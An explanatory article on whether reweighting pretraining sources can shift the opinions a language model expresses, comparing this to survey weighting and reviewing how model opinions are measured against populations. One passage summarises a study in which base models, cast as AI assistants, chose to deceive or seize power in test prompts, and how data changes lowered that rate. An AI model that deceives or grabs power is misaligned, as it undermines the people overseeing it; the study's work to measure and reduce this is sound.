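# Reweighting Pretraining Data to Change the Opinions and Values a Language Model Expresses

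## Training data, mixture weights and the values a model expresses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. This text, called the corpus, comes from sources such as web pages, encyclopedias, scientific papers, computer code and discussion forums. Developers decide how much of the training each source makes up, usually to improve the model's performance on mathematics, coding and factual questions. The same corpus also contains arguments about taxes, immigration and religion, and the trained model will answer questions on those subjects. Survey statisticians have long corrected samples that contain too many of one kind of person by giving everyone else's answers more weight. Developers could in principle do the same with text, giving some sources more weight to bring the model's opinions closer to those of a chosen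 population.

In an invented example, a crawl of news and commentary sites makes up 70% of the training data, and 8% of its text is political. A discussion forum makes up 10%, and 10% of its text is political. Code and scientific papers make up the remaining 20% and contain no political text, so the crawl supplies about 85% of the political text. Rent control takes up the same share of the political text in both sources, and 35% of the crawl's passages about it are in favour, compared with 65% of the forum's. If the developer doubles the forum's weight to 20% and shrinks the other two sources in proportion, the forum's share of the political text rises from about 15% to 29%, and the share of rent control passages that are in favour rises from about 40% to about 44%.

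The developer cannot tell from this arithmetic whether the finished model will favour rent control more often, and if so by how much, or whether any change will last through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

Evidence from real corpora gives some reason to expect that changing the training data would change a model's opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and classified about 5.4% of the pretraining documents, excluding code and mathematics, as left- or right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated with the models' positions at 0.88 on average. But they warn that this does not establish that altering the data would shift a model in proportion. The positions in the pretraining corpora are also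 so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that comparing these corpora reveals little about what a different one would do.

Developers can't avoid choosing a mixture by leaving the corpus alone, because its make-up shifts anyway. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 58% of politically neutral news outlets ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A developer who respects those requests and uses everything else the crawler collects gets fewer neutral outlets without setting any weights.

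### From tokens to an assistant

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average over the corpus of

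−log p(next token | preceding tokens).

If "rent control is a" continues with "good" in 40% of its occurrences and with "bad" in 60%, a model minimizes its loss by predicting those same probabilities. Training doesn't distinguish opinions from other regularities in the text, which is the basic reason to think that proportions in the corpus might affect the opinions a model expresses.

Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens selected mainly for code, mathematics and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. In all three stages, the model learns to predict the next token. The result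 is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning (imitating example conversations), preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (practising on tasks that return a reward).

The boundaries between training stages are somewhat loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any intermediate phase that mixes more specialized data with general pretraining text. Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a model often take someone else's base model and train it further on next-token prediction, which is called continued pretraining.

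Developers set mixture weights at pretraining and again at midtraining. They also choose proportions among post-training datasets, but those are largely examples of how the assistant should respond, so reweighting them is a different kind of intervention.

### Sources and their weights

A source, or domain, is a group of documents that gets one weight. Write π_k for the weight of source k, meaning the share of training tokens that come from it. The weights cannot be negative and they sum to one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, give the standard formulation: if P_k is the distribution of text within source k, the model trains on

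P = π_1 P_1 + π_2 P_2 + … + π_n P_n.

Changing the mixture means changing the π's and leaving every P_k alone.

The Olmo 3 data show how far mixture weights can differ from the proportions of the data the developers collected. The shares and passes below are calculated from the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Source | Share of collected text | Share of training mix (π_k) | Average passes over the source |
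|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Upsampling a source means giving it a larger share of training than it has in the collected corpus. This doesn't always require repetition, since the developers upsampled the academic PDFs and still did not use all of them. But repetition limits how far a small source can be upsampled. If a source holds N_k tokens and training runs for T tokens, the model passes over the source π_k T / N_k times on average, and Ettinger and colleagues avoided more than roughly four to seven passes. Under that limit, a newspaper archive of 20 billion tokens can fill at most about 2.3% of the mix in a run of 6 trillion tokens. A developer who wants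 to amplify a small community's writing will reach the limit quickly.

Mixture weights can apply to groups of text defined by topic or format as well as by origin. Most modern corpora are a single large web crawl, and in *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to divide such a crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. "Politics" made up 7.9% of the text. They then searched for the topic weights that would most improve scores on two benchmarks. Politics rose to 9.6% in the mix for MMLU, a test of exam-style knowledge, and fell to 5.5% in the mix for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they tuned the format weights for both tests at once, news articles fell from 9.0% to 3.1%. So developers who tune mixtures for performance already reweight political text, without any political aim. Chen and colleagues describe the usual goal as low loss on held-out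 text. Weights can also be chosen to bring one model closer to another, as in *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), and they could be chosen to bring a model's opinions closer to a population's.

The formula for P has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose a prompt x is the start of a text and y is a possible continuation. A perfect predictor of the mixture would give y the probability

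Σ_k w_k(x) P_k(y | x), where w_k(x) = π_k P_k(x) / Σ_j π_j P_j(x).

Source k's influence on the continuation depends on π_k multiplied by how typical the prompt is of that source. A prompt in unmistakable forum slang gets forum continuations under almost any weights. Doubling the forum's weight has the most effect on prompts that could have come from either the forum or another source. Real models only approximate this predictor, and post-training pulls them away from it, but the same change of weights can still have a large effect under one phrasing of a question and hardly any under another.

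### Opinions, dispositions and knowledge of other people

A model's expressed opinion is the answer, or the distribution of answers, it gives to a question on which people disagree. For example, if we ask a model "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" a hundred times, the number of replies for, against and neutral is its expressed opinion for that wording and setting.

A value disposition is a tendency to favour one consideration over another that persists when the prompt and the situation change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgments in diverse contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space as 95,000 human survey profiles. Each model's answers scattered around a centre, and in 11 of 21 representative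 models the scatter was smaller than in the least varied national group of humans. This stability is evidence only about survey-style answers, whereas a disposition should also show up in choices.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much each attribute counted, then predicted the choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80% of the time, so the models did have consistent priorities. Yet the attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the highest estimated importance only 61% of the time. Part of that gap may be error in the estimates. Even so, a questionnaire about what a model cares about is a poor substitute for observing its choices.

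A model's knowledge of other people's opinions is distinct from the opinions it expresses. A model may correctly report that most Poles agree with a statement, but choose "disagree" when a user asks for its own answer. More Polish text in the corpus might make the report more accurate without changing the model's own answer.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured this kind of gap by asking three models to stand in for the people of 66 countries and regions. They recorded the percentages a model wrote down for each answer option and the probabilities it assigned to the options when it had to pick one. The two had different top answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The written percentages were also closer to the real survey results. For Qwen2.5-72B, they scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.765 for the answer probabilities. The two methods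 did about equally well on the top answer alone, and most of the difference arose because the answer probabilities were concentrated on one or two options where real populations divide. Because the models were playing a role, these results don't measure their default opinions. But an experimenter who reads only the written percentages can credit a model with a population's views when the model would seldom express them.

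### Four operations on training data

People use "changing the training data" for at least four different things, and evidence about one of them transfers badly to the others.

*Reweighting* keeps the documents and changes their proportions. This is what the developer with the forum does.

*Removal* takes documents out of the training data. Dropping a whole source is the limiting case of reweighting, with π_k = 0. But filters usually remove documents from many sources, which changes the text within each source as well as the weights. In the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, a widely used quality filter raised the share of text about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, although it wasn't designed to select for politics.

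*Addition* brings in newly written text, often produced by another model for the purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both removal and addition, measuring how often a model made bad choices when a prompt cast it as an AI assistant with a chance to deceive or seize power. They removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that a blocklist flagged, mostly discussion of AI, and replaced them by resampling the remaining text, which increased its weight. The base model's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. In a separate run, they kept the original corpus and added about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, and the rate fell to 9%.

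They call this second treatment "upsampling", but under the definition used above it is addition, because the documents were new. Those documents described situations close to the test questions, with about 2,800 documents per question, although the improvement carried over to questions for which they had written no documents. No existing source is that concentrated on one subject. A developer who can only increase the weight of an existing forum, which also contains jokes, quarrels and off-topic threads, should not expect the same improvement from 1% of the tokens.

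*Training on desired answers* shows the model a question and the reply it should give. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training and classified their replies to contested questions as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of fine-tuning. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, moved toward support by 0.15. Preference optimization on standard datasets then changed their stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly take the same side.

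This last operation clearly works, and for many purposes it takes fewer resources than reweighting, but someone has to supply the answers. Reweighting is attractive because a developer would only have to choose how much weight to give different people's writing.

### What would count as success

A developer who reweights text to change a model's opinions needs to state a target, which is the distribution of answers that some population gives to each question. The reweighting succeeds if the model's answers move closer to that target by roughly the amount the developer forecast before training. Developers need the forecast because a full pretraining run is too expensive for trial and error. They also need to measure distance from the target, because a model can move in the right direction and overshoot. If 55% of the target population favours rent control and the model's support goes from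 30% to 95%, its distance from the target grows from 25 to 40 percentage points.

The shift should also hold when the prompt is reworded. Ceron and colleagues put each political statement to a model in 72 versions, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversed form, and sampled each version 30 times. Negations are especially useful because a model that has merely become more agreeable will agree with both a statement and its opposite. If only one wording were tested, that agreeableness could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

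The shift also has to survive post-training, since hardly anyone talks to a base model. This is a serious hurdle, because Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training and found that the benefit of adding examples of good AI behaviour persisted. But their model with added examples of bad AI behaviour was worse than the untreated model before post-training and better afterwards, so an experimenter who tests only the base model can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

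Reweighting can also reduce a model's capabilities, because the weights sum to one and giving more to forum text leaves less for code, mathematics or science. Tice and colleagues found that adding about 1% of the text lowered scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points on average. Shifting as broad a set of opinions as a population holds could take a far larger share of the mixture if done by reweighting alone.

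## How survey statisticians correct an unrepresentative sample

Giving some respondents more weight than others removes nearly all of the error in some polls and very little in others. A developer who wants to weight text the same way needs to know why the results differ.

The target population is the group whose opinions the pollster wants to estimate, such as all adults in the United States. The pollster draws the sample from a list or channel called a sampling frame, and most frames leave some people out. For example, in the Household Pulse survey, one of three examined in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), the US Census Bureau could contact only about 81% of the households on its address file, because it had no mobile number or email address for the rest. A cell is a group of people who share every characteristic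 the pollster weights on, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree. A survey weight is the number of people a respondent counts as, usually scaled so that the average is one.

### Poststratification

The simplest method is poststratification, which gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

w = (the cell's share of the population) / (the cell's share of the sample).

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll about some policy. Of these, 800 are graduates, 70% of whom support the policy, and 200 are non-graduates, 40% of whom support it. The raw result is 64% support. But only 40% of the population has a degree, so each graduate gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each non-graduate a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted estimate is

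0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%.

The pollster has learned nothing new about either group. Support is still 70% in one and 40% in the other, and only the groups' shares of the total have changed. Similarly, a developer who changes mixture weights does not change the text within each source.

A respondent's weight, unlike their age or income, depends on who else answered the survey. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) gives the example of seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 presidential election. The polls had identical designs and the same target population, but the weight of a man relative to a woman ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because the samples happened to contain different proportions of men.

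Weighting costs precision. In the invented poll, 200 non-graduates now supply 60% of the estimate, so a few unusual people among them can move it noticeably. Statisticians summarize the loss as an effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise. The usual formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here both are 1, so the effective sample size is 1,000/2 = 500, and the margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. (The formula is a rule of thumb. A direct calculation from the two groups' answers gives about 527.)

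Pollsters can limit this loss if they accept a slightly worse match to the population. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) treats the choice of weights as an optimization problem that trades off matching the known population shares against keeping the weights close to equal. The method also lets pollsters cap each weight at, say, twice the average.

### Raking

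The number of cells grows quickly as the pollster adds characteristics. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, tried to weight a Pew Research Center poll of 2,062 people from October 2016 on eight characteristics, including education, income, race and party. These gave 12,347 possible combinations, and the cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Poststratification can't correct for an empty cell, because it has no respondents to weight up.

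Raking avoids this problem by matching each characteristic separately. Suppose the pollster also knows that half the population is female. The pollster first weights the sample to match the population's education shares, then multiplies those weights by further factors to match its shares of women and men. The second step shifts the education shares slightly, so the pollster repeats both steps until both sets of shares match. The table gives the weighted number of people in each cell as the process goes on.

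| | Respondents | Education adjusted | Sex adjusted | Education adjusted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate women | 480 | 240 | 182 | 174 |
| Graduate men | 320 | 160 | 235 | 226 |
| Non-graduate women | 140 | 420 | 318 | 328 |
| Non-graduate men | 60 | 180 | 265 | 272 |
| *Graduates, share of total* | 80% | 40% | 41.7% | 40% |
| *Women, share of total* | 62% | 66% | 50% | 50.2% |

After three steps the totals are almost right, and another round or two removes the remaining error. Barratt and colleagues explain that this procedure ends with the most evenly spread weights that meet all the targets (the maximum-entropy weights).

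Raking can match the total for every characteristic and still get combinations of characteristics wrong. In this sample, women made up a smaller share of graduates than of non-graduates, and raking preserves that association. After weighting, they are 43% of graduates and 54% of non-graduates. If women are half of both groups in the population, the weighted sample contains too few graduate women. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evaluations of the 2016 US election polls that traced substantial bias to pollsters' failure to adjust for combinations of education, race and region. A pollster can also rake on pairs of characteristics, but then some groups become small again and the weights become erratic.

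### Weighting by estimated response probability

If a pollster knows each person's chance of being in the sample, the right weight is one divided by that chance. *Non-randomly missing data is hard*, a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of inclusion, who gets a weight of 5 to stand in for four similar people who are missing. The pollster knows these chances in a random sample where everybody answers, because the pollster set them, but has to estimate them for volunteers.

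Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe one way to do this. They pooled their volunteer sample with a dataset built to resemble the whole adult population, and trained a classifier to tell which of the two a record came from. A person with characteristics x then got the weight

w(x) = Pr(population | x) / Pr(sample | x).

Respondents who resemble people who seldom volunteer get higher weights than those who resemble typical volunteers. The classifier can use many characteristics at once, so the pollster doesn't have to define cells. But it can give a few people very large weights, which reduces the effective sample size.

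Weighting respondents by the inverse of their estimated response probability is closely related to poststratification. If the pollster estimates a cell's response probability as the fraction of its members who responded, the inverse of that fraction is the poststratification weight, up to a constant factor. All these methods correct for differences in the characteristics the pollster has recorded, and correct for other differences only by luck.

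### What has to be true for the weights to work

Suppose the pollster in the example had invited 1,000 non-graduates, of whom 200 answered and 80 supported the policy. Among the 800 who did not answer, only 220 support it. Support among all the invited non-graduates is then 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, instead of the 40% in the sample. If the figure for graduates is accurate, true public support is

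0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%.

The weighted estimate of 52% is 6 points too high, which is more than its margin of error. The pollster cannot detect this error from the weights, because they depend only on education and are still 0.5 and 3. The sample also looks the same as before.

Weighting has enlarged this part of the error. The sample overstates non-graduates' support by 10 points, which added 2 points to the estimate when they were a fifth of the sample and adds 6 now that they count for three fifths. Weighting still helps overall, because it removes a 16-point error that came from having too many graduates. If graduates and non-graduates had held similar views, there would have been little of that error to remove, and weighting would have made the estimate worse. Mercer and colleagues mention two earlier comparisons of online surveys in which demographic weighting did make some estimates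 worse.

The pollster assumes that every cell in the population has a real chance of appearing in the sample, and that the people in a cell who respond resemble those who don't. The pollster must also know each cell's share of the population or, for raking, the share of each characteristic. Surveys often fail to meet these conditions, and it is far from clear that training text could meet them.

Even population shares can be hard to establish. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million computer-generated profiles of South Koreans with official figures for age, sex and province. The largest gap in any group's share was 1.81 percentage points when measured against the resident register for April 2026, but only 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes citizens living abroad and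 the census figure does not, so the "known" shares depend partly on whom the pollster decides to count and when. The United States has no official count of political party affiliation, although party is one of the characteristics pollsters would most like to weight on.

The assumption that respondents resemble non-respondents is the hardest to check. *Non-probability samples*, from the textbook *Bit by Bit*, points out that a pollster who cares about a single question can make a weaker assumption, that within each cell the chance of responding is unrelated to the answer to that question. Even this assumption fails for some questions. People who volunteer are also more willing to take surveys, so surveys overstate volunteering however finely the pollster divides the public by age or education. Smaller cells usually make the assumption more believable, since young female graduates in Alaska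 are more alike than Alaskans in general, but each cell then has fewer respondents.

### The Xbox polls and the choice of variables

The best-known success with a badly skewed sample used a statistical model to handle that trade-off. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled Xbox users during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Of the 345,858 people who answered, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

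Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Many cells had few or no respondents, so averaging the answers within each cell would not have worked. They instead fitted a multilevel regression, which estimates an effect for each category, such as a state, age group or party, and moves effects estimated from little data toward the average. The estimate for older Hispanic women in Ohio thus draws on the effects estimated for older people, Hispanic people, women and Ohio. They then averaged the cell estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the electorate, which is ordinary poststratification.

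The corrected estimate for the day before the election missed Barack Obama's 52% share of the two-party vote by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across states was 2.5 points. Even for women over 65, few of whom are likely to use a games console, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

The regression was only partly responsible for this impressive result. Wang and colleagues also knew each respondent's party, ideology and previous vote, which strongly predict the next vote, and they could take the cells' population shares from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. Andrew Mercer, the first author of the Pew study, made this point in an exchange with Gelman published as *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*. He had met researchers who concluded from the Xbox paper that the method could correct any sample, when it had also needed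 strong predictors and reliable population figures for them. Gelman largely agreed, and added that a more complex model is valuable because it lets the pollster adjust for more variables without making the estimates too noisy.

The Pew study tested how much the choice of variables and method matters. Mercer and colleagues collected more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that maintain panels of online volunteers. They weighted random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people by seven procedures that used raking, response-probability weighting and matching (keeping only those respondents who best resemble a reference sample), alone or in combination. They applied each procedure once with demographic variables alone, and once with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added. Then they compared the results with figures from high-quality surveys on 24 topics, from smoking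 to voting.

| Adjustment | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Demographic variables | about 7.6 |
| Demographic and political variables, raking | 6.3 |
| Demographic and political variables, best procedure | 6.0 |

Adding the political variables cut the average error by about 1.4 points, whereas no elaborate method beat simple raking by more than 0.3. The political variables helped most on subjects close to politics. On questions about voting and contacting officials, weighting on demographic and political variables together cut the error from 22.3 points to 10.6, while demographics alone cut it by only 2.9 points. On personal finances, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. Demographic weighting had a modest benefit partly because the companies had already filled demographic quotas, which left less to correct. Even the best procedure left about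 70% of the original error.

Weighting also changed estimates of opinions for which no true figure exists. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under Obama, was 51% after raking on demographics and 46% after Mercer and colleagues added the political variables. Each weighted sample matched the population on the variables used to weight it.

### Why more data does not cure the bias

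In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win the US presidency by a landslide. Franklin Roosevelt carried every state but two. The magazine had reached mainly its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones, as Wang and colleagues recount. Xiao-Li Meng later worked out exactly how this kind of bias interacts with sample size, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018).

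Take a population of N people, of whom n respond. Let Y be a person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let R be 1 if the person responds and 0 otherwise. The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance of Y and R divided by the response rate n/N. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between giving a certain answer and responding at all. The square root measures how much of the population is missing. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is largest when opinion is evenly divided. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any sample, whatever the cause of the error.

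A tiny ρ can badly distort an estimate when the population is large. *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, retells Meng's example of a survey of 2.3 million American voters, about 1% of the electorate. The sample matches the electorate on every demographic variable, but Donald Trump's supporters are 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond. Suppose the electorate is evenly split, and 0.95% of his supporters respond compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's share of the sample is then 47.5% instead of 50%. In the formula, ρ is about −0.005, the square root is about 10 and σ is 0.5, which gives the same error of 2.5 points.

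A random sample of only 400 people typically misses by that much too, so Meng puts the effective size of the 2.3 million responses at about 400, a loss of 99.98%. The conventional margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point, so the pollster would be nearly certain of a wrong answer. Demographic weighting would not help, because the sample already matches the population on demographics.

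In a random sample, ρ arises only by chance and shrinks just enough as the population grows to cancel the growth of the square root. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ depends on their behaviour and nothing makes it shrink, so for a given ρ and sample size, the error grows roughly with the square root of the population. Meng found this pattern in a large survey of the 2016 election, where Trump's actual vote tended to lie further outside the survey's confidence interval in states with more voters.

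To apply the same formula to a weighted poll, the pollster replaces R with R multiplied by the person's weight, and n with the effective sample size from the weights. Good weights bring ρ closer to zero, but they also reduce the effective sample size, which enlarges the square root. They improve the estimate only if the first change reduces the error more than the second increases it. The pollster can also convert the remaining error into the size of a random sample that would typically have an error as large. For the invented poll with its 6-point error, that size is about 70 people, far fewer than the 500 calculated from the weights alone.

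### Three surveys of vaccination

Calculating ρ requires the true population value, which is rarely known for opinions. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses administered. They compared those counts with the weighted estimates of three online surveys of American adults. By mid-May 2021, the largest survey was the least accurate.

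| Survey | Typical responses | Main weighting variables | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, sex, state | 17 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, sex, education, race, region, income, usually party | 4.2 |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The errors in the two big surveys also grew during the spring, so the surveys overstated both the share of people vaccinated and how much it rose.

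Missing variables explain part of this. The Facebook survey did not weight on education. After weighting, people with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its sample but 39% of adults. But the Household Pulse survey matched the population on education and race after weighting on both, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Within those groups, vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond, or some respondents must have reported vaccinations they had not had. Bradley and colleagues suspect that party and rural residence, which neither survey used for weighting, contributed to the error. The Census Bureau could not have weighted on party because the law forbids it to ask about party.

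Bradley and colleagues also tested how much of the small survey's advantage came from its better weights. When they reweighted one wave of Axios-Ipsos using only the Facebook survey's variables, age and sex, its overestimate grew from 1 point to 2. The Facebook survey was off by 11 points at the time. Most of the difference must therefore have arisen before weighting, probably during recruitment. Ipsos invites people by post from a national list of addresses and lends tablets to those without internet access. However, a small sample does not guarantee quality. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure.

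*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where the weighted international version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average in mid-2021, compared with 14 points for a survey about a tenth of its size. Weighting worked better in Germany. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (Von Glasenapp, 2025) compared surveys with official vaccination figures and found that weights improved the estimates for adults under 60 in 18 of 23 surveys. But the average error fell only from 11 points to 9, a smaller proportional reduction than Pew's best procedure achieved.

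One remedy is to weight on the answer itself when its true share in the population is known. Bradley and colleagues report that from June 2021 another American panel, AP-NORC, weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the share of vaccinated respondents equalled the CDC's figure. This removes the error in estimated vaccination by construction, but it improves other answers only to the extent that they are related to vaccination. Pollsters usually have no official count to check those answers against.

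## How a model's opinions are measured against a population's

Experimenters compare a model with a population by comparing their distributions of answers to the same question. The population's distribution comes from a weighted survey and includes any error that remains after weighting. The model's distribution depends on how the experimenter obtains it, and the same model can look evenly divided under one method and almost unanimous under another.

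### Getting a distribution of answers from a model

A widely used method measures a model's opinions by the probabilities it assigns to survey answers. The experimenter writes a survey question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) illustrate the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat. Its log probabilities were −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Exponentiating these numbers and rescaling them to sum to one gives 55%, 45% and almost zero for the rest.

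A model that gives "support" a probability of 55% and "oppose" 45% answers "support" every time if it outputs only its most likely answer, a setting known as greedy decoding, so its answers never reveal the 45%. Greedy decoding can also hide or exaggerate small changes of opinion. If a model's probability of supporting rent control rose from 40% to 44%, like the share of favourable passages in the earlier example, greedy decoding would show no change, yet a rise from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal.

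With repeated sampling, the experimenter draws many answers at random according to the model's probabilities and counts the results. This also works for models whose probabilities are not public, and for answers given after written reasoning. But telling 40% support from 44% on a single question takes about 2,400 answers from each model (at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power), although averaging over many questions reduces the number.

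How closely a model appears to match a population can depend on whether its answers are sampled or decoded greedily. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions and computed the mean squared difference between their answers and each country's averages, with all scales converted to 0–1. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its sampled answers differed from American ones by 0.022 and its greedy answers by 0.188. For comparison, the most dissimilar pair of countries, Germany and Iran, differed by 0.069.

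An experimenter can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that this predicts polls more accurately and less overconfidently than role-play or option probabilities do. Liu and colleagues, who showed how often the stated percentages disagree with the model's own answers, also measured how evenly each method spreads answers over the options. The average entropy, which is higher for more even distributions, was 0.77 for the real populations, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the option probabilities. Because stated percentages are predictions about other people, they can only supplement a measurement of the opinions a model expresses.

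A model can also answer survey questions in its own words instead of choosing a lettered option. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models reply as if in an interview, and another model assigned each reply to one of the survey's options. The second model's assignments agreed with a human expert's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This method removes any effect of the options' order but adds classification errors, which could differ between two models that write in different styles.

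### The representativeness score

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the weighted answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. They score a model's representativeness as the average over questions of

1 − W/(N − 1),

where N is the number of options, leaving out refusals, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the population's. To find W, imagine each distribution as piles of probability on a row of options. W is the least total movement that turns one set of piles into the other, counting each unit of probability once for every step it moves. The largest possible W is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

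Suppose 40% of people choose "strongly agree", 30% "agree", 20% "disagree" and 10% "strongly disagree". If a model always answers "strongly agree", matching this distribution would require moving 30% of its probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The table gives the scores of several imaginary models.

| Model's answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | W | Score |
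|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 (same as the public) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (random) | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 (always the commonest answer) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 (the public's opinions reversed) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Random answering scores higher than always giving the public's most common answer, which scores no better than reversing public opinion. The score is a reasonable measure of distance between distributions, but a value such as 0.8 means little unless the experimenter also reports the score for random answering on the same questions.

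Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers its score even when that option is popular. Santurkar and colleagues recommend using their dataset to probe model behaviour, not as a target to optimize. Whether a perfect match would be desirable depends on which population a model should represent.

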